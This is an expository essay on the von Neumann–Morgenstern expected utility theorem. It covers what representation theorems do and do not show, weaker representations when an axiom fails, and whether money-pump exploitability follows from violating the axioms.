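Squaring u also keeps the four prizes in order, but the concert falls to 0.49 and the dinner to 0.16. The even chance of the concert then has an expected utility of 0.245, more than the dinner's, so the preference is reversed. Fishburn points out that it matters whether such a transformation is applied to the utilities of the prizes or to the expected utilities of the lotteries. Squaring the expected utilities gives 0.1225 for the gamble and 0.16 for the dinner, which is the right order. These squared scores rank every lottery correctly, but a lottery's score is no longer the average of its prizes'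 scores.

### Where the construction fails without each axiom

All four axioms are needed, and dropping any one of them can stop the construction.

| Axiom removed | Step that can fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Finding the matching ticket | The person has a gap between the concert and every ticket from 60 to 80 per cent |
| Transitivity | Choosing a best prize | The person prefers the weekend to the concert, the concert to the dinner and the dinner to the weekend |
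| Independence | Replacing a prize with its ticket | The concert is as good as a 70 per cent ticket, but an even chance of it is better than a 35 per cent ticket |
| Continuity | Finding the matching ticket | The person prefers the concert to every ticket short of certainty, but prefers the weekend itself to the concert |

A more natural continuity example than the concert is a person who prefers coffee to tea, but prefers tea to every gamble between coffee and a fatal allergic reaction. None of those gambles is exactly as good as tea, so the procedure can't assign tea a utility. If one of the axioms fails, some weaker kinds of representation are still possible, but a single utility function with expected values is not.

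Like the theorem's statement, the proof involves no trade, loss or sequence of choices. The measurer has to ask questions in some order, but the order doesn't affect the result. Replacing the concert with a ticket only changes the description, and nobody pays anything for it. Any contradiction in the proof is between a supposed preference and the axioms.

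## What "can be represented as maximising expected utility" means

Writers often say that someone whose preferences satisfy the four axioms "can be represented as maximising expected utility". The theorem does not show that the person thinks in terms of expected utility or that they should choose by it, though shortening the phrase to "maximises expected utility" can suggest either.

### The same preferences from different calculations

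The person at the drinks machine had utilities of 10 for coffee, 7 for tea and 0 for milk, so a three-quarters chance of coffee and a one-quarter chance of milk beat tea by 7.5 to 7. A second person might score coffee at 1,024, tea at 128 and milk at 1, then raise each score to the power of its probability and multiply the results instead of averaging. The coffee button then scores 1,024^¾ × 1^¼, or about 181, which also beats tea's 128. Because the three scores are 2¹⁰, 2⁷ and 2⁰, the product is always 2 raised to the power of the expected utility, so the two people rank every lottery over these drinks the same way. A third person might have the same preferences out of habit, without using numbers.

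The theorem applies equally to all three, because it concerns only their preferences. For this reason, economists often write that such people choose "as if" they were maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves wrote that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compare the mistake to thinking a cash machine is a human bank teller because it can be represented as a teller who never tires. In their main example, Sherlock Holmes really does maximise expected utility at first. A blow to the head then gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. Holmes now wants to endanger Irene Adler and is confident that a certain action would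 do so, yet he still prefers the action that keeps her safe. A representation theorem assigns him the same utilities as before, although they no longer describe what he wants.

Perhaps nobody's desires and preferences could differ so completely, but that is a claim about minds, and it needs evidence from outside the theorem.

### Utility, welfare and strength of desire

The word "utility" is older than the theorem and used to mean something different. Fishburn (1988), in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, traces the older idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who proposed in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to a person the richer that person is. On this view, someone might refuse an even chance of winning $21,000 or losing $20,000, even though the bet gains $500 on average, because the loss would take away more value than the win would add. In the VNM theory, we instead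 construct the utilities from facts like this refusal, so the utilities can't also explain it.

In the 1920s and 1930s a few economists tried to measure the older kind of utility without using gambles. In Fishburn's example, you look for a sum such that you prefer $100 to it as strongly as you prefer it to nothing. If that sum is $40, then $40 lies halfway between $0 and $100 in strength of preference. But if you are also indifferent between a sure $30 and an even chance of $0 or $100, then $30 is the halfway point on your VNM utility scale. Both scales are unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and the axioms do not require them to agree. They may differ because you dislike risk more than the declining value of money can account for.

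Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered whether people might have a "specific utility of gambling" and concluded that the idea could not be stated consistently within their axioms. The utilities of the outcomes already reflect any taste or distaste for risk that is compatible with the axioms.

VNM utility represents a person's preferences, not their welfare. If a parent with one umbrella prefers that the child stay dry, the outcome where the parent gets wet has the higher utility for the parent, whether the preference comes from love, duty or fear of disapproval. VNM utilities also can't be compared between people. If coffee has a utility of 10 for one person and 5 for another, this doesn't show who wants it more, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.

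### Does the theorem give anyone a reason to maximise?

The theorem is a conditional, so it doesn't show that people ought to satisfy the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg show that even if people ought to satisfy them, it doesn't follow that they ought to maximise expected utility. In their example, drinking a glass of aged whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, judged by what he really wants, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. His preferences as a whole could still match those of a puritan who maximises expected utility. Jones would then satisfy every axiom while acting against his own desires.

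To close the gap, we need the further premise that the utilities in the representation are the agent's real ones. Meacham and Weisberg argue that defenders of this premise face a dilemma. If it is a factual claim about minds, there is little evidence for it, since experiments show that people regularly violate the axioms and nobody has studied the minds of people who don't. If it is a definition of "utility", then everyone who satisfies the axioms maximises expected utility automatically, and telling them to do so adds nothing.

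The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* partly answers the second half of the dilemma. Even if we define utility through preferences, the definition can fail to apply, because no utility function fits someone who violates an axiom. So "maximise expected utility" still has content, but only that of the axioms.

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that the theorem is irrelevant if we want to show only that people should choose as if they maximised expected utility, because we assumed as much when we accepted the axioms. They are right that the theorem gives us no new reason to choose this way, but it does show what accepting the axioms commits us to. It is not obvious from the four axioms that a person's answers about a few simple tickets determine all their other preferences, or that any rule whose ranking of lotteries matches no expected-utility ranking must break one of the axioms.

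Much of the philosophical debate concerns theorems such as Savage's, which derive probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Lyle Zynda argued in 2000 that these probabilities are no more privileged than the utilities. Suppose someone's confidence runs from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, so that a probability p becomes 9p + 1. Heads on a fair coin then gets 5.5. If the person subtracts 1 and divides by 9 before weighing the outcomes, every preference stays the same. *Realism and representations in decision theory* extends the argument with further examples, including one that replaces p with a wavy curve. Zynda concluded that only the features common to all such representations are real, for example that a person thinks rain more likely than snow.

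Meacham and Weisberg reply that this throws away too much. People also think some things are much more likely than others, and these differences affect how long they hesitate before betting. As another repair, the philosopher David Christensen proposed that rationality requires people to prefer to stake a prize on whatever they think more likely. But a person on the 1-to-10 scale meets that requirement too, so it can't show that rational confidence must follow the laws of probability. The VNM theorem avoids this part of the dispute because it takes the probabilities as given, but the same problem remains for utilities, as the person who multiplies scores at the drinks machine shows.

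In response, Kenny Easwaran's *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) reverses the argument, starting with the agent's probabilities and utilities and deriving what the agent ought to prefer. One rule is to prefer an act that gives a better outcome however things turn out. Another is to be indifferent between two acts if the first is better by some amount in some cases and worse by the same amount in equally probable cases. Suppose a fair coin toss gives 10 units of utility on heads and 0 on tails. Compared with a sure 5, it is 5 better on heads and 5 worse on tails, so the two are equally good. A sure 5 is better than a sure 4 whichever way the coin lands, so the toss is also better than a sure 4. Rules of this kind recover all the preferences that expected utility gives between acts whose expected utilities are finite.

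Unlike the VNM theorem, this argument supports maximising a quantity that the agent already has. But it requires that differences in utility are meaningful before we consider any gambles, which the ordinalists doubted. Someone who dislikes risk for its own sake will also reject the second rule, and Easwaran suggests a modified version for such people.

Philosophers and economists still disagree about which reading of the utilities is better. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) defends the view that preferences and beliefs are mental states as real as electrons, not just redescriptions of behaviour. *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (Okasha, 2016) agrees that this mentalist view is preferable for describing people, but argues that the behavioural one is indispensable for saying how they should choose. *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision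 theory* (Thoma, 2021) defends the behavioural reading of preferences even for everyday explanations of what people do.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out a practical difficulty with the behavioural reading, which is that offering someone a choice can change what they believe. If a stranger offers you either peace in Syria or the ability to play the piano, you learn something surprising about the stranger, and your choice may not reveal what you preferred a minute earlier. Choices can also mislead when people misunderstand the options, as when someone turns down a real banana because they think it is wax. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, argues that even complete facts about an agent's choices would leave its beliefs and desires radically underdetermined.

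### How finely should we describe outcomes?

Meacham and Weisberg mention people who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Both trips save $10. To make these choices fit expected utility, we could suppose that people enjoy a bargain, and that 20% off is a better bargain than about 0.4% off. Saving $10 on groceries is then a different outcome from saving $10 on a computer. People may really think this way, but we can make almost any choice fit expected utility by redescribing the outcomes like this.

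John Broome's example of Maurice shows why we sometimes need to distinguish outcomes more finely. Maurice prefers Rome to the mountains, because mountains frighten him. He prefers staying at home to Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay. If we treat staying at home as a single outcome, these preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity. The cycle disappears if we distinguish staying at home after turning down Rome from staying at home after turning down the mountains. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home instead of Rome, Rome, the mountains, and home instead of the mountains.

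Suppose someone picks an apple over a pear, a pear over an orange and an orange over an apple, for no reason. We can treat "an apple when a pear was on offer" and "an apple when an orange was on offer" as different outcomes, and do the same with the other fruit, which gives six outcomes. If we assign a utility of 1 to the three the person picked and 0 to the three they refused, and rank all lotteries over the six by expected utility, then every choice maximises expected utility and all four axioms hold. This method works for any set of choices between pairs of options, so if there are no limits on how we describe outcomes, the axioms rule out no such choices.

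It also creates comparisons that nobody could test. To find out whether the person prefers an apple when a pear was on offer to an apple when an orange was on offer, we would have to offer a choice between the two, and then neither description would be true. The theorem still requires the person to have a preference. Similarly, if we avoid a violation of independence by distinguishing ordinary milk from milk after just missing a coffee, the axioms cover a lottery that gives milk after just missing a coffee with certainty, even though there would be no chance of coffee to miss.

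In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The earlier presence of a pear is no reason to prefer one apple to another just like it, so there is only one apple outcome, and the fruit-picker's preferences are cyclic after all. Cowardice is at least a plausible reason, so Maurice may have a defence. The person who is disappointed about the coffee may have one too.

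The drawback of Broome's remedy is that we can no longer use the axioms to judge preferences by their form alone. We can't tell whether Maurice violates transitivity until we have decided whether it is rational to care about cowardice, and we can't use the theorem to decide that. *Decision Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate, but Broome's remedy requires us to answer some questions of that kind.

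Another approach is to let the agent decide which differences between outcomes matter. Gustafsson's outcomes cover everything the agent cares about, and Easwaran similarly holds that if an agent prefers one way of getting an outcome to another, the theorist hasn't distinguished the outcomes finely enough. This respects unusual tastes, but it makes violations hard to prove. The fruit-picker need only insist that the missing pear matters. To check, we would have to know what the person really cares about, and we can't learn that from a list of choices. Thoma (2021, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts a limited version of this point. Economists who infer preferences from choices must assume something about the agent's mind to describe the options, although Thoma argues that preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour.

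A claim that someone satisfies or violates the axioms is incomplete without a list of outcomes and a reason for using that list.

### What remains when one axiom fails

Once we have settled what the outcomes are, preferences that violate an axiom may still have plenty of structure, whether or not they expose the person to exploitation. For each axiom, mathematicians have found weaker representations of preferences that violate it, though they sometimes had to adjust the other axioms too.

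**Without continuity.** Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of utility functions u₁, u₂, … in order of priority can replace the single one. If EU₁ is expected utility calculated with u₁, and so on, then

X ≻ Y exactly when EUₖ(X) > EUₖ(Y) at the first k where the two differ.

The result needs the biconditional version of independence. The tea drinker, for example, won't accept any risk of a fatal allergic reaction for the sake of a coffee. The first function assigns −1 to the reaction and 0 to every drink, and the second ranks the drinks. A coffee with a one-in-a-billion risk has a lower expected value than tea on the first function, so the second, which ranks coffee higher, isn't used. Between two options with the same risk, the person picks the better drink. Decision theorists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter.

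**Without completeness.** Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves doubted that people can always compare two options, and they remarked that without this assumption one would get "a many-dimensional vector concept of utility". They did not develop the idea. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that there can still be a single function u that respects all the preferences the agent has, in the sense that

if X ≻ Y, then EU(X) > EU(Y).

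The converse may fail, because u also ranks options between which the agent has a gap. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok obtained an exact representation by using a whole set U of utility functions:

X ≽ Y exactly when EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every u in U.

They assumed the biconditional version of independence and a stronger form of continuity. Take the person who can't rank tea against cold milk, even after someone adds a penny to the tea. Two functions are enough:

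| | Milk | Tea | Tea and a penny |
|---|---|---|---|
| First function | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Second function | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Average of the two | 2.5 | 2 | 3 |

Both functions rank tea with a penny above plain tea, so the person prefers it. The two functions rank milk differently relative to each tea, so the person has a gap between milk and each tea. The average of the two functions is a function of Aumann's kind. It correctly ranks tea with a penny above plain tea, but it also ranks milk between the two teas, which the person does not.

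**Without independence.** If preferences are complete, transitive and continuous in a suitably strong sense, some numerical score still ranks all lotteries, but it can take almost any form. John Quiggin narrowed the possibilities in 1982 by replacing independence with a weaker condition. The result is rank-dependent utility, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the ranking as well as on its probability. In a common modern version, with the outcomes o₁, …, oₙ listed from worst to best, a lottery X has the score

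V(X) = u(o₁) + w(P₂)[u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + … + w(Pₙ)[u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)].

Here Pᵢ is the probability of getting oᵢ or something better, and w is an increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. Each step up from the worst outcome is weighted by w(Pᵢ), the adjusted probability of getting at least that far. If w(P) = P, the score is ordinary expected utility.

For example, let w(P) = P/(2 − P), which reduces every chance short of certainty, and let coffee have a utility of 1, tea 0.65 and milk 0. Tea for certain scores 0.65 and the coffee button scores 0.6, so the person chooses tea. Suppose the machine then works only half the time and otherwise gives milk. The tea button scores about 0.217 and the coffee button about 0.231, so the person switches to coffee, which violates independence. Meacham and Weisberg list rank-dependent theories among those that model people's actual choices better than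 expected utility does.

**Without transitivity.** Fishburn gives up the idea of scoring lotteries one at a time. In his skew-symmetric bilinear theory, a function φ compares two outcomes directly, and φ(a, b) is positive if the agent prefers a to b. Skew-symmetry means that φ(b, a) = −φ(a, b). If X gives outcome oᵢ with probability pᵢ, and Y gives oⱼ with probability qⱼ, then

X ≻ Y exactly when the sum of pᵢqⱼφ(oᵢ, oⱼ) over all pairs i, j is greater than 0.

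Expected utility is the special case φ(a, b) = u(a) − u(b). The general theory weakens independence as well as transitivity. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee, and φ is 1 for each preference. If a gamble gives an even chance of coffee or milk, then φ(gamble, tea) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, so the person is indifferent between the gamble and tea.

This person has no favourite among the three drinks, but φ is 0 when an equal chance of all three is compared with any lottery over them, so the person prefers none of those lotteries to it. Fishburn's book connects such cases with von Neumann's minimax theorem from game theory. The theorem guarantees that for any finite set of outcomes and any φ of this kind, there is at least one lottery over the outcomes to which no other is preferred.

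## Does exploitability follow from the theorem?

To get from the theorem to the stronger claim, we need the premise that violating any one of the axioms leads to dominated plans. This premise combines four statements:

- An agent that violates completeness will follow a dominated plan in some situation.
- An agent that violates transitivity will do so.
- An agent that violates independence will do so.
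- An agent that violates continuity will do so.

Neither the theorem nor its proof uses any of these. We need all four because an agent may violate just one axiom.

The statements can be a little weaker if we take the axioms in order. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues for completeness without assuming any other axiom. His argument for transitivity then assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and the one for continuity assumes all three. These four arguments would be enough, because every unrepresentable agent violates some axiom first in this order. But the stronger claim is false as it stands if even one agent violates a single axiom and never follows a dominated plan, and there are such agents for continuity and for completeness.

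### Lives first, then money

Suppose a rescue service ranks lotteries by the expected number of lives saved, and uses expected money only to break ties. Let L(X) be the expected number of lives saved in lottery X, and M(X) the expected money left over. Then X ≽ Y exactly when L(X) > L(Y), or L(X) = L(Y) and M(X) ≥ M(Y).

These lexicographic preferences are complete, because we can always compare two pairs of numbers this way, and transitive, for the same reason that alphabetical order is. They also satisfy independence. If a mixture gives Y with probability p, replacing Y with X changes the expected lives by p(L(X) − L(Y)) and the expected money by p(M(X) − M(Y)). Since p is above 0, the mixture with X is better than the mixture with Y exactly when X is better than Y.

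These preferences violate continuity. Saving four people for £400 is better than saving four for £1,000, which is better than saving three for £400. Continuity requires that some mixture of the best and worst of these options be better than the £1,000 rescue. But any chance of the worst, however small, brings the expected number of lives saved below four, which makes the mixture worse. Therefore no utility function represents these preferences.

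The service now faces a series of choices. Four people are in the water, and a storm is as likely as calm weather. The service will see the weather before it chooses between a lifeboat, which costs £400, and a helicopter, which costs £1,000. The helicopter always saves all four. The lifeboat saves all four in calm weather but only three in a storm.

| Plan | Expected lives saved | Expected cost |
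|---|---|---|
| Lifeboat in either weather | 3.5 | £400 |
| Lifeboat in a storm, helicopter in calm weather | 3.5 | £700 |
| Helicopter in a storm, lifeboat in calm weather | 4 | £700 |
| Helicopter in either weather | 4 | £1,000 |

The service can find its best plan by backward induction, working from the last choices back to the first. It would send the helicopter in a storm, to save the fourth person, and the lifeboat in calm weather, to save £600. These choices make up the third plan in the table, which the service also ranks highest overall.

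### Why backward induction always finds the best plan

The same is true for this agent in any finite decision tree with known probabilities. The proof shows that at every point in the tree, the agent likes the plan found by backward induction at least as much as any other plan from there on. It works backwards from the ends of the tree, where the agent has nothing left to choose.

At a chance event, suppose the result already holds on every branch. Let the branches have probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, all above 0. Let Xᵢ be the lottery that backward induction gives on branch i, and Yᵢ the lottery that some other plan gives there. The difference in expected lives between the two plans is

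p₁[L(X₁) − L(Y₁)] + … + pₖ[L(Xₖ) − L(Yₖ)].

No term is negative, because the agent finds Xᵢ at least as good as Yᵢ. If the sum is positive, the agent prefers the backward-induction plan. If the sum is zero, every term is zero, so each Xᵢ has at least as much expected money as Yᵢ. The backward-induction plan then has at least as much expected money overall.

At a choice, every plan consists of one of the available options and a continuation. The agent predicts how it would continue after each option, and by the previous steps, no other continuation is better than the predicted one. It then picks the best option, given those continuations. By transitivity, the agent likes the resulting plan at least as much as any other.

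This agent cares only about lives and money. A plan that dominated its chosen plan would be at least as good in both respects and better in one, so the agent would prefer it. But the agent prefers no plan to the one it chose. It therefore never follows a dominated plan in a finite tree, although no utility function represents its preferences.

This proof does not use continuity. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, reach the same conclusion for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and each action affects its reward and its next state. Their agents also have lexicographic preferences, such as putting safety before everything else. If there are finitely many states and actions, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, some fixed policy with one action for each state is best from every starting state,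 as with ordinary rewards. This holds even for problems that never end.

It does not extend to every way of putting safety first. An agent might instead maximise money subject to a limit on expected harm. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that such an agent may have to choose at random to do as well as possible, and its best policy may depend on where it starts. Preferences of this kind violate both independence and continuity.

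*Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011) gives the general condition for backward induction to work: an option that is not optimal in one part of the tree must never belong to an optimal plan for the whole tree. Otherwise backward induction could discard an option that the best overall plan needs.

### Having a best plan is not quite enough

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, show that an agent can have an optimal policy even if its preferences violate the usual form of independence. For problems with a fixed number of steps, it is enough that the preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy a condition they call consistency (if X ≽ Y, then XpZ ≽ YpZ). The agent can then find an optimal policy by working backwards.

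One of their examples is an agent that regards some event as an unacceptable risk. The agent compares lotteries by an ordinary expected score if the event is impossible, but if there is any chance of it, only the size of that chance matters. A climber with these preferences who faces an unavoidable one-in-a-thousand risk of a fatal fall is indifferent between keeping £5 and giving it away, so giving it away is among the climber's best plans. Yet keeping the money dominates giving it away, because the climber does care about money when there is no risk, and if they survive they will be £5 poorer for nothing.

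So proving that an agent follows a plan it ranks best does not by itself show that it avoids dominated plans. The agent must also rank every dominated plan below the plan that dominates it. The rescue service does this, since it always prefers an extra £5 when the expected lives are equal. The climber does not, because adding a risk of death to both options removes the climber's preference for keeping the £5, which violates the strong version of independence.

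A theorem by the economist Peter Hammond also separates continuity from the other axioms. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, studies behaviour that avoids predictable mistakes. In Savage's example of such a mistake, a man buying a new car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference seems trifling, although he would never pay that much for a radio if he already had the car. Hammond proves that preferences can explain behaviour that avoids such mistakes in every finite decision tree if and only if they are complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and a similar principle for events without given probabilities. Continuity is a separate assumption, which Hammond adds to rule out preferences like the rescue service's.

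Hammond's theorem does include completeness, but largely because of how Hammond defines preference. He counts an option as at least as good as another if choosing it from the pair would not be regrettable, and he assumes that every pair contains at least one option that would not be regrettable to choose. Together, the definition and the assumption rule out preferential gaps, so the theorem can't show that an agent with gaps would make predictable mistakes.

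Hammond's trees, like the proof above, exclude branches with zero probability. Another of his papers, *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, allows probabilities that are infinitely small but not zero, and still derives an ordering that satisfies independence.

Gustafsson accepts that some agents violate only continuity and are safe from a sure loss. His example in *Money-Pump Arguments* is an agent that first minimises the chance of the worst outcome, then the chance of the second worst, and so on. The book's argument for continuity therefore relies on a weaker kind of exploitation, in which the loss is almost certain.

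### Replacing indifference with gaps

*Money-Pump Arguments* also gives an even simpler counterexample for completeness. The expected-utility maximiser at the drinks machine is indifferent between tea and a 70 per cent chance of coffee, with milk otherwise. The counterexample is an agent with the same strict preferences, but with a preferential gap wherever the maximiser is indifferent between two different lotteries.

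The new preferences violate completeness, because neither tea nor the gamble is now at least as preferred as the other. They satisfy the other three axioms. Independence and continuity hold because they involve only strict preferences, which have not changed. Transitivity holds because one lottery is now at least as preferred as a different one only if its expected utility is higher.

Yet the change does not affect how the person can be exploited. Suppose they never choose an option when they prefer another that is available. This rule depends only on strict preferences, so it allows the same choices as before at every point in every decision tree. If the person never followed a dominated plan before the change, they will not follow one after it.

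These gaps are unusual because any improvement closes them, whereas the gap between tea and cold milk survived an extra penny. Gustafsson concludes that completeness has no practical content unless something more distinguishes a gap from indifference, so he treats gaps as surviving at least some small changes. There is a separate money-pump argument about whether such gaps expose an agent to exploitation.

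### Are these agents expected-utility maximisers in all but name?

A defender of the stronger claim could reply that these agents are hardly exceptions. For the person with the relabelled preferences this is fair. Their utilities still satisfy

X ≻ Y exactly when EU(X) > EU(Y),

and nothing they do distinguishes them from someone who is indifferent. The defender can therefore restate the claim so that it covers only agents whose strict preferences do not fit any utility function in this way. The restated claim avoids the counterexample, but it no longer matches the theorem, which concerns representing the whole relation ≽.

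The reply is weaker for the rescue service. In any one finite tree, some utility function gives the same ranking of plans. In the example, the smallest difference in expected lives is 0.5 and the largest difference in expected cost is £600, so valuing each life at £2,000 and subtracting the cost puts the four plans in the right order. But suppose the service could save £1 by accepting a one-in-a-million chance of one more death. At £2,000 a life, the extra risk costs only a fifth of a penny, so accepting it has the higher expected utility, yet the service refuses. We could raise the value of a life, but then a smaller risk would produce the same disagreement, so no single value works in every tree.

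We should expect ties in expected lives in a money pump that trades only in goods and cash, because no lives are at stake. The service refuses to pay for nothing in these trades because it uses money to break ties. If it cared only about expected lives, it would be an expected-utility maximiser, but it would be indifferent to paying for nothing. So even if ties are rare elsewhere, we can't treat the service as simply maximising expected lives.

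A particular argument may require only that an agent behave like some expected-utility maximiser in each tree. If so, anyone making the argument should state that premise and defend it directly. If we count every agent that avoids dominated plans as effectively an expected-utility maximiser, the stronger claim becomes true by definition and gives us no information about how agents behave.

### Losing money while satisfying the axioms

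The converse claim, that representable agents are safe from exploitation, doesn't follow from the theorem either. Suppose a collector owns picture A and has a utility of 10 for their favourite of two pictures, A and B, 0 for the other and 1 for each dollar. A is the favourite on Sunday, but the pictures' utilities swap overnight, so on Monday the collector pays a dealer $1 to exchange A for B. The utilities swap back that night, and on Tuesday the collector pays another $1 to exchange B for A. The collector now owns the same picture as on Sunday and has $2 less.

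The collector's preferences satisfied all four axioms on each day. The theorem is about one set of preferences, so it does not rule out a loss caused by differences between two sets.

Foresight would prevent this loss. If the collector knew on Monday that they would want A back on Tuesday, they would expect Monday's exchange to leave them with A and $2 less, and would refuse. But the dealer can change the offers. Suppose the collector owns B on Monday, when they prefer it, and knows that the dealer will offer A for it on Tuesday. On Monday, the dealer offers to cancel Tuesday's exchange for $1. If the collector refuses, they will trade B away on Tuesday and end up with A, which has a utility of 0 by Monday's standards. If they pay, they will have B and $1 less, for a utility of 9. So they pay, although refusing both offers would have left them with B and the dollar, which they prefer on both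 days to B without it.

This assumes the collector cares only about what they own at the end. If they enjoy having their favourite picture on the wall for a day, the outcomes should include that enjoyment, and the payments may have been worthwhile.

It isn't clear that the collector's preferences on either day are at fault. The philosopher Brian Hedden compares an agent at different times to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose sensibly but both end up worse off than they could have been. Gustafsson replies that those players want different things, whereas the agent in a money pump has the same preferences throughout and should be able to coordinate with itself. That reply doesn't apply to the collector, who wants different things on Monday and Tuesday.

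### What has to be added

Before we can call a set of preferences exploitable, we need several premises that are not in the theorem.

| Premise | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| The agent chooses according to its preferences | An agent with perfectly good preferences loses money by choosing at random |
| The preferences stay the same during the series of choices | The agent pays to reverse its own earlier decisions, like the collector |
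| The agent knows which offers are coming | A better-informed trader profits from the agent's ignorance |
| The agent has something to pay with | Nobody can take anything from it |
| Following a dominated plan is a mistake | The loss has no bearing on whether the preferences are rational |

The link between preference and choice must also cover later choices. An agent using backward induction predicts its own future behaviour and compares the results. *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes decision-tree separability, meaning that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. An agent that sticks to earlier plans for their own sake may violate this premise.

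A money pump doesn't have to take money, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in an agent giving away money it doesn't care about. The argument requires that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefer some soured version of X to Y, such as X with slightly less of something it values. This can fail if the agent cares only about things that come in whole units. An agent that prefers X to Y by less than the value of its smallest coin won't pay a coin to exchange Y for X. Gustafsson suggests that the exploiter could then ask for a small chance of taking the coin. The agent's loss is no longer certain, but the exploiter still risks nothing.

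The last premise connects the loss to irrationality. In Gustafsson's formulation, it is irrational to knowingly end up with a soured version of what you would have had by refusing every offer. A further principle extends the criticism to people who never meet an exploiter: if some possible situation would force anyone with certain preferences to be irrational, those preferences are irrational in every situation. Merely predicting losses doesn't require this principle, but it does require evidence that the situation will arise.

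The trades also have to be possible. If a cycle depends on outcomes that nobody can offer together, such as an orange and the fruit-picker's "apple when a pear was on offer", the usual series can't take place.

### Why a stable expected-utility agent is safe

With these premises, a shorter version of the proof for the rescue service works for an agent that maximises expected utility. At a chance event, a plan's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities on the branches, so a plan with the highest expected utility on every branch also has the highest average. At a choice, the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility, given what it would do later. Working back from the ends of a finite tree, the agent therefore reaches a plan with the highest expected utility. If the agent always prefers a dominating plan to the plan it dominates, every dominated plan has a lower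 expected utility than some other plan, so the agent can't choose it.

The proof requires stable preferences, because at each choice the agent assumes that its later self will use the same utilities. It also takes the probabilities as given, so it does not rule out exploiting an agent whose probabilities are inconsistent. Finally, it assumes that some plan has the highest value, which is guaranteed only when there are finitely many plans.

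### Infinite series of offers

Suppose a trader offers you £1 again and again, without end. You can stop whenever you like and keep what you have, but if you accept every offer, you must return all the money and pay an extra £1. Someone who prefers more money to less, and looks only at the next offer, always accepts and ends up £1 poorer. This is a simple version of a case in *Money-Pump Arguments*.

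Here there is no best plan. Stopping after 100 offers is worse than stopping after 101, which is worse than stopping after 102, and accepting every offer is worse than any of these. Every plan is dominated by our definition, so every agent follows a dominated plan, whether or not expected utility represents its preferences. The same thing happens with a single choice if someone promises to pay you any whole number of pounds you name, because you could always have named a higher number.

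Critics have used such cases to argue that money-pump arguments prove too much, since they would also imply that merely preferring more money to less is irrational. Gustafsson replies that missing a gain is different from being exploited. If you stop after 100 offers, you miss the next £1, but you are still £100 better off than if you had refused every offer. Only someone who accepts every offer pays for something they could have kept for free.

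Gustafsson then argues that rationality can't require you to accept every offer. If it did, you could predict at the start that accepting the first would eventually cost you £1. You would be better off refusing it, which contradicts the assumption that you must accept. To show that accepting every offer is not even permissible, Gustafsson needs a more cautious rule, which forbids an option if one of its permissible results is worse than every permissible result of some alternative. If accepting every offer were permissible, accepting the first could lead to a loss of £1, while refusing it would leave you with what you had. The rule would then forbid accepting the first offer, which again contradicts the assumption.

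These arguments don't settle when to stop. Always refusing at once isn't safe, because the trader could begin by asking for 50p to go away, and refusing every later offer is better than paying that. You might plan to stop after a million offers, but you would then have the same reason to continue as before. You could also refuse each offer with a probability of one in a thousand. You would then be certain to stop eventually and would gain £999 on average, provided that you didn't ignore the result and draw again. Gustafsson favours acting only on reasons that you would still accept at later choices, and thinks this supports walking away with what you started with, but he only sketches the idea.

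## Cyclic preferences: building a money pump that survives foresight

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) contains the first published money pump, in which a cynical head of department offers a Mr S. a choice of three job contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

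Mr S. prefers A to B because the higher rank matters more to him than $500, and B to C for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because $1,000 makes up for the lower rank. Each preference seems reasonable on its own, but together they form a cycle.

The head of department sees that Mr S. prefers B to C and lets him have B for a bribe of $25. Mr S. then pays another $25 to exchange B for A. As Mr S. walks away, the head of department points out that Mr S. prefers C to A and offers to arrange that exchange too, for another payment. Davidson and his co-authors credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, the candidate starts with A, pays a dean $20 for each of three exchanges, and ends up with A again and $60 less. Edwards, Lindman and Phillips coined the name "money pump" later, in 1965.

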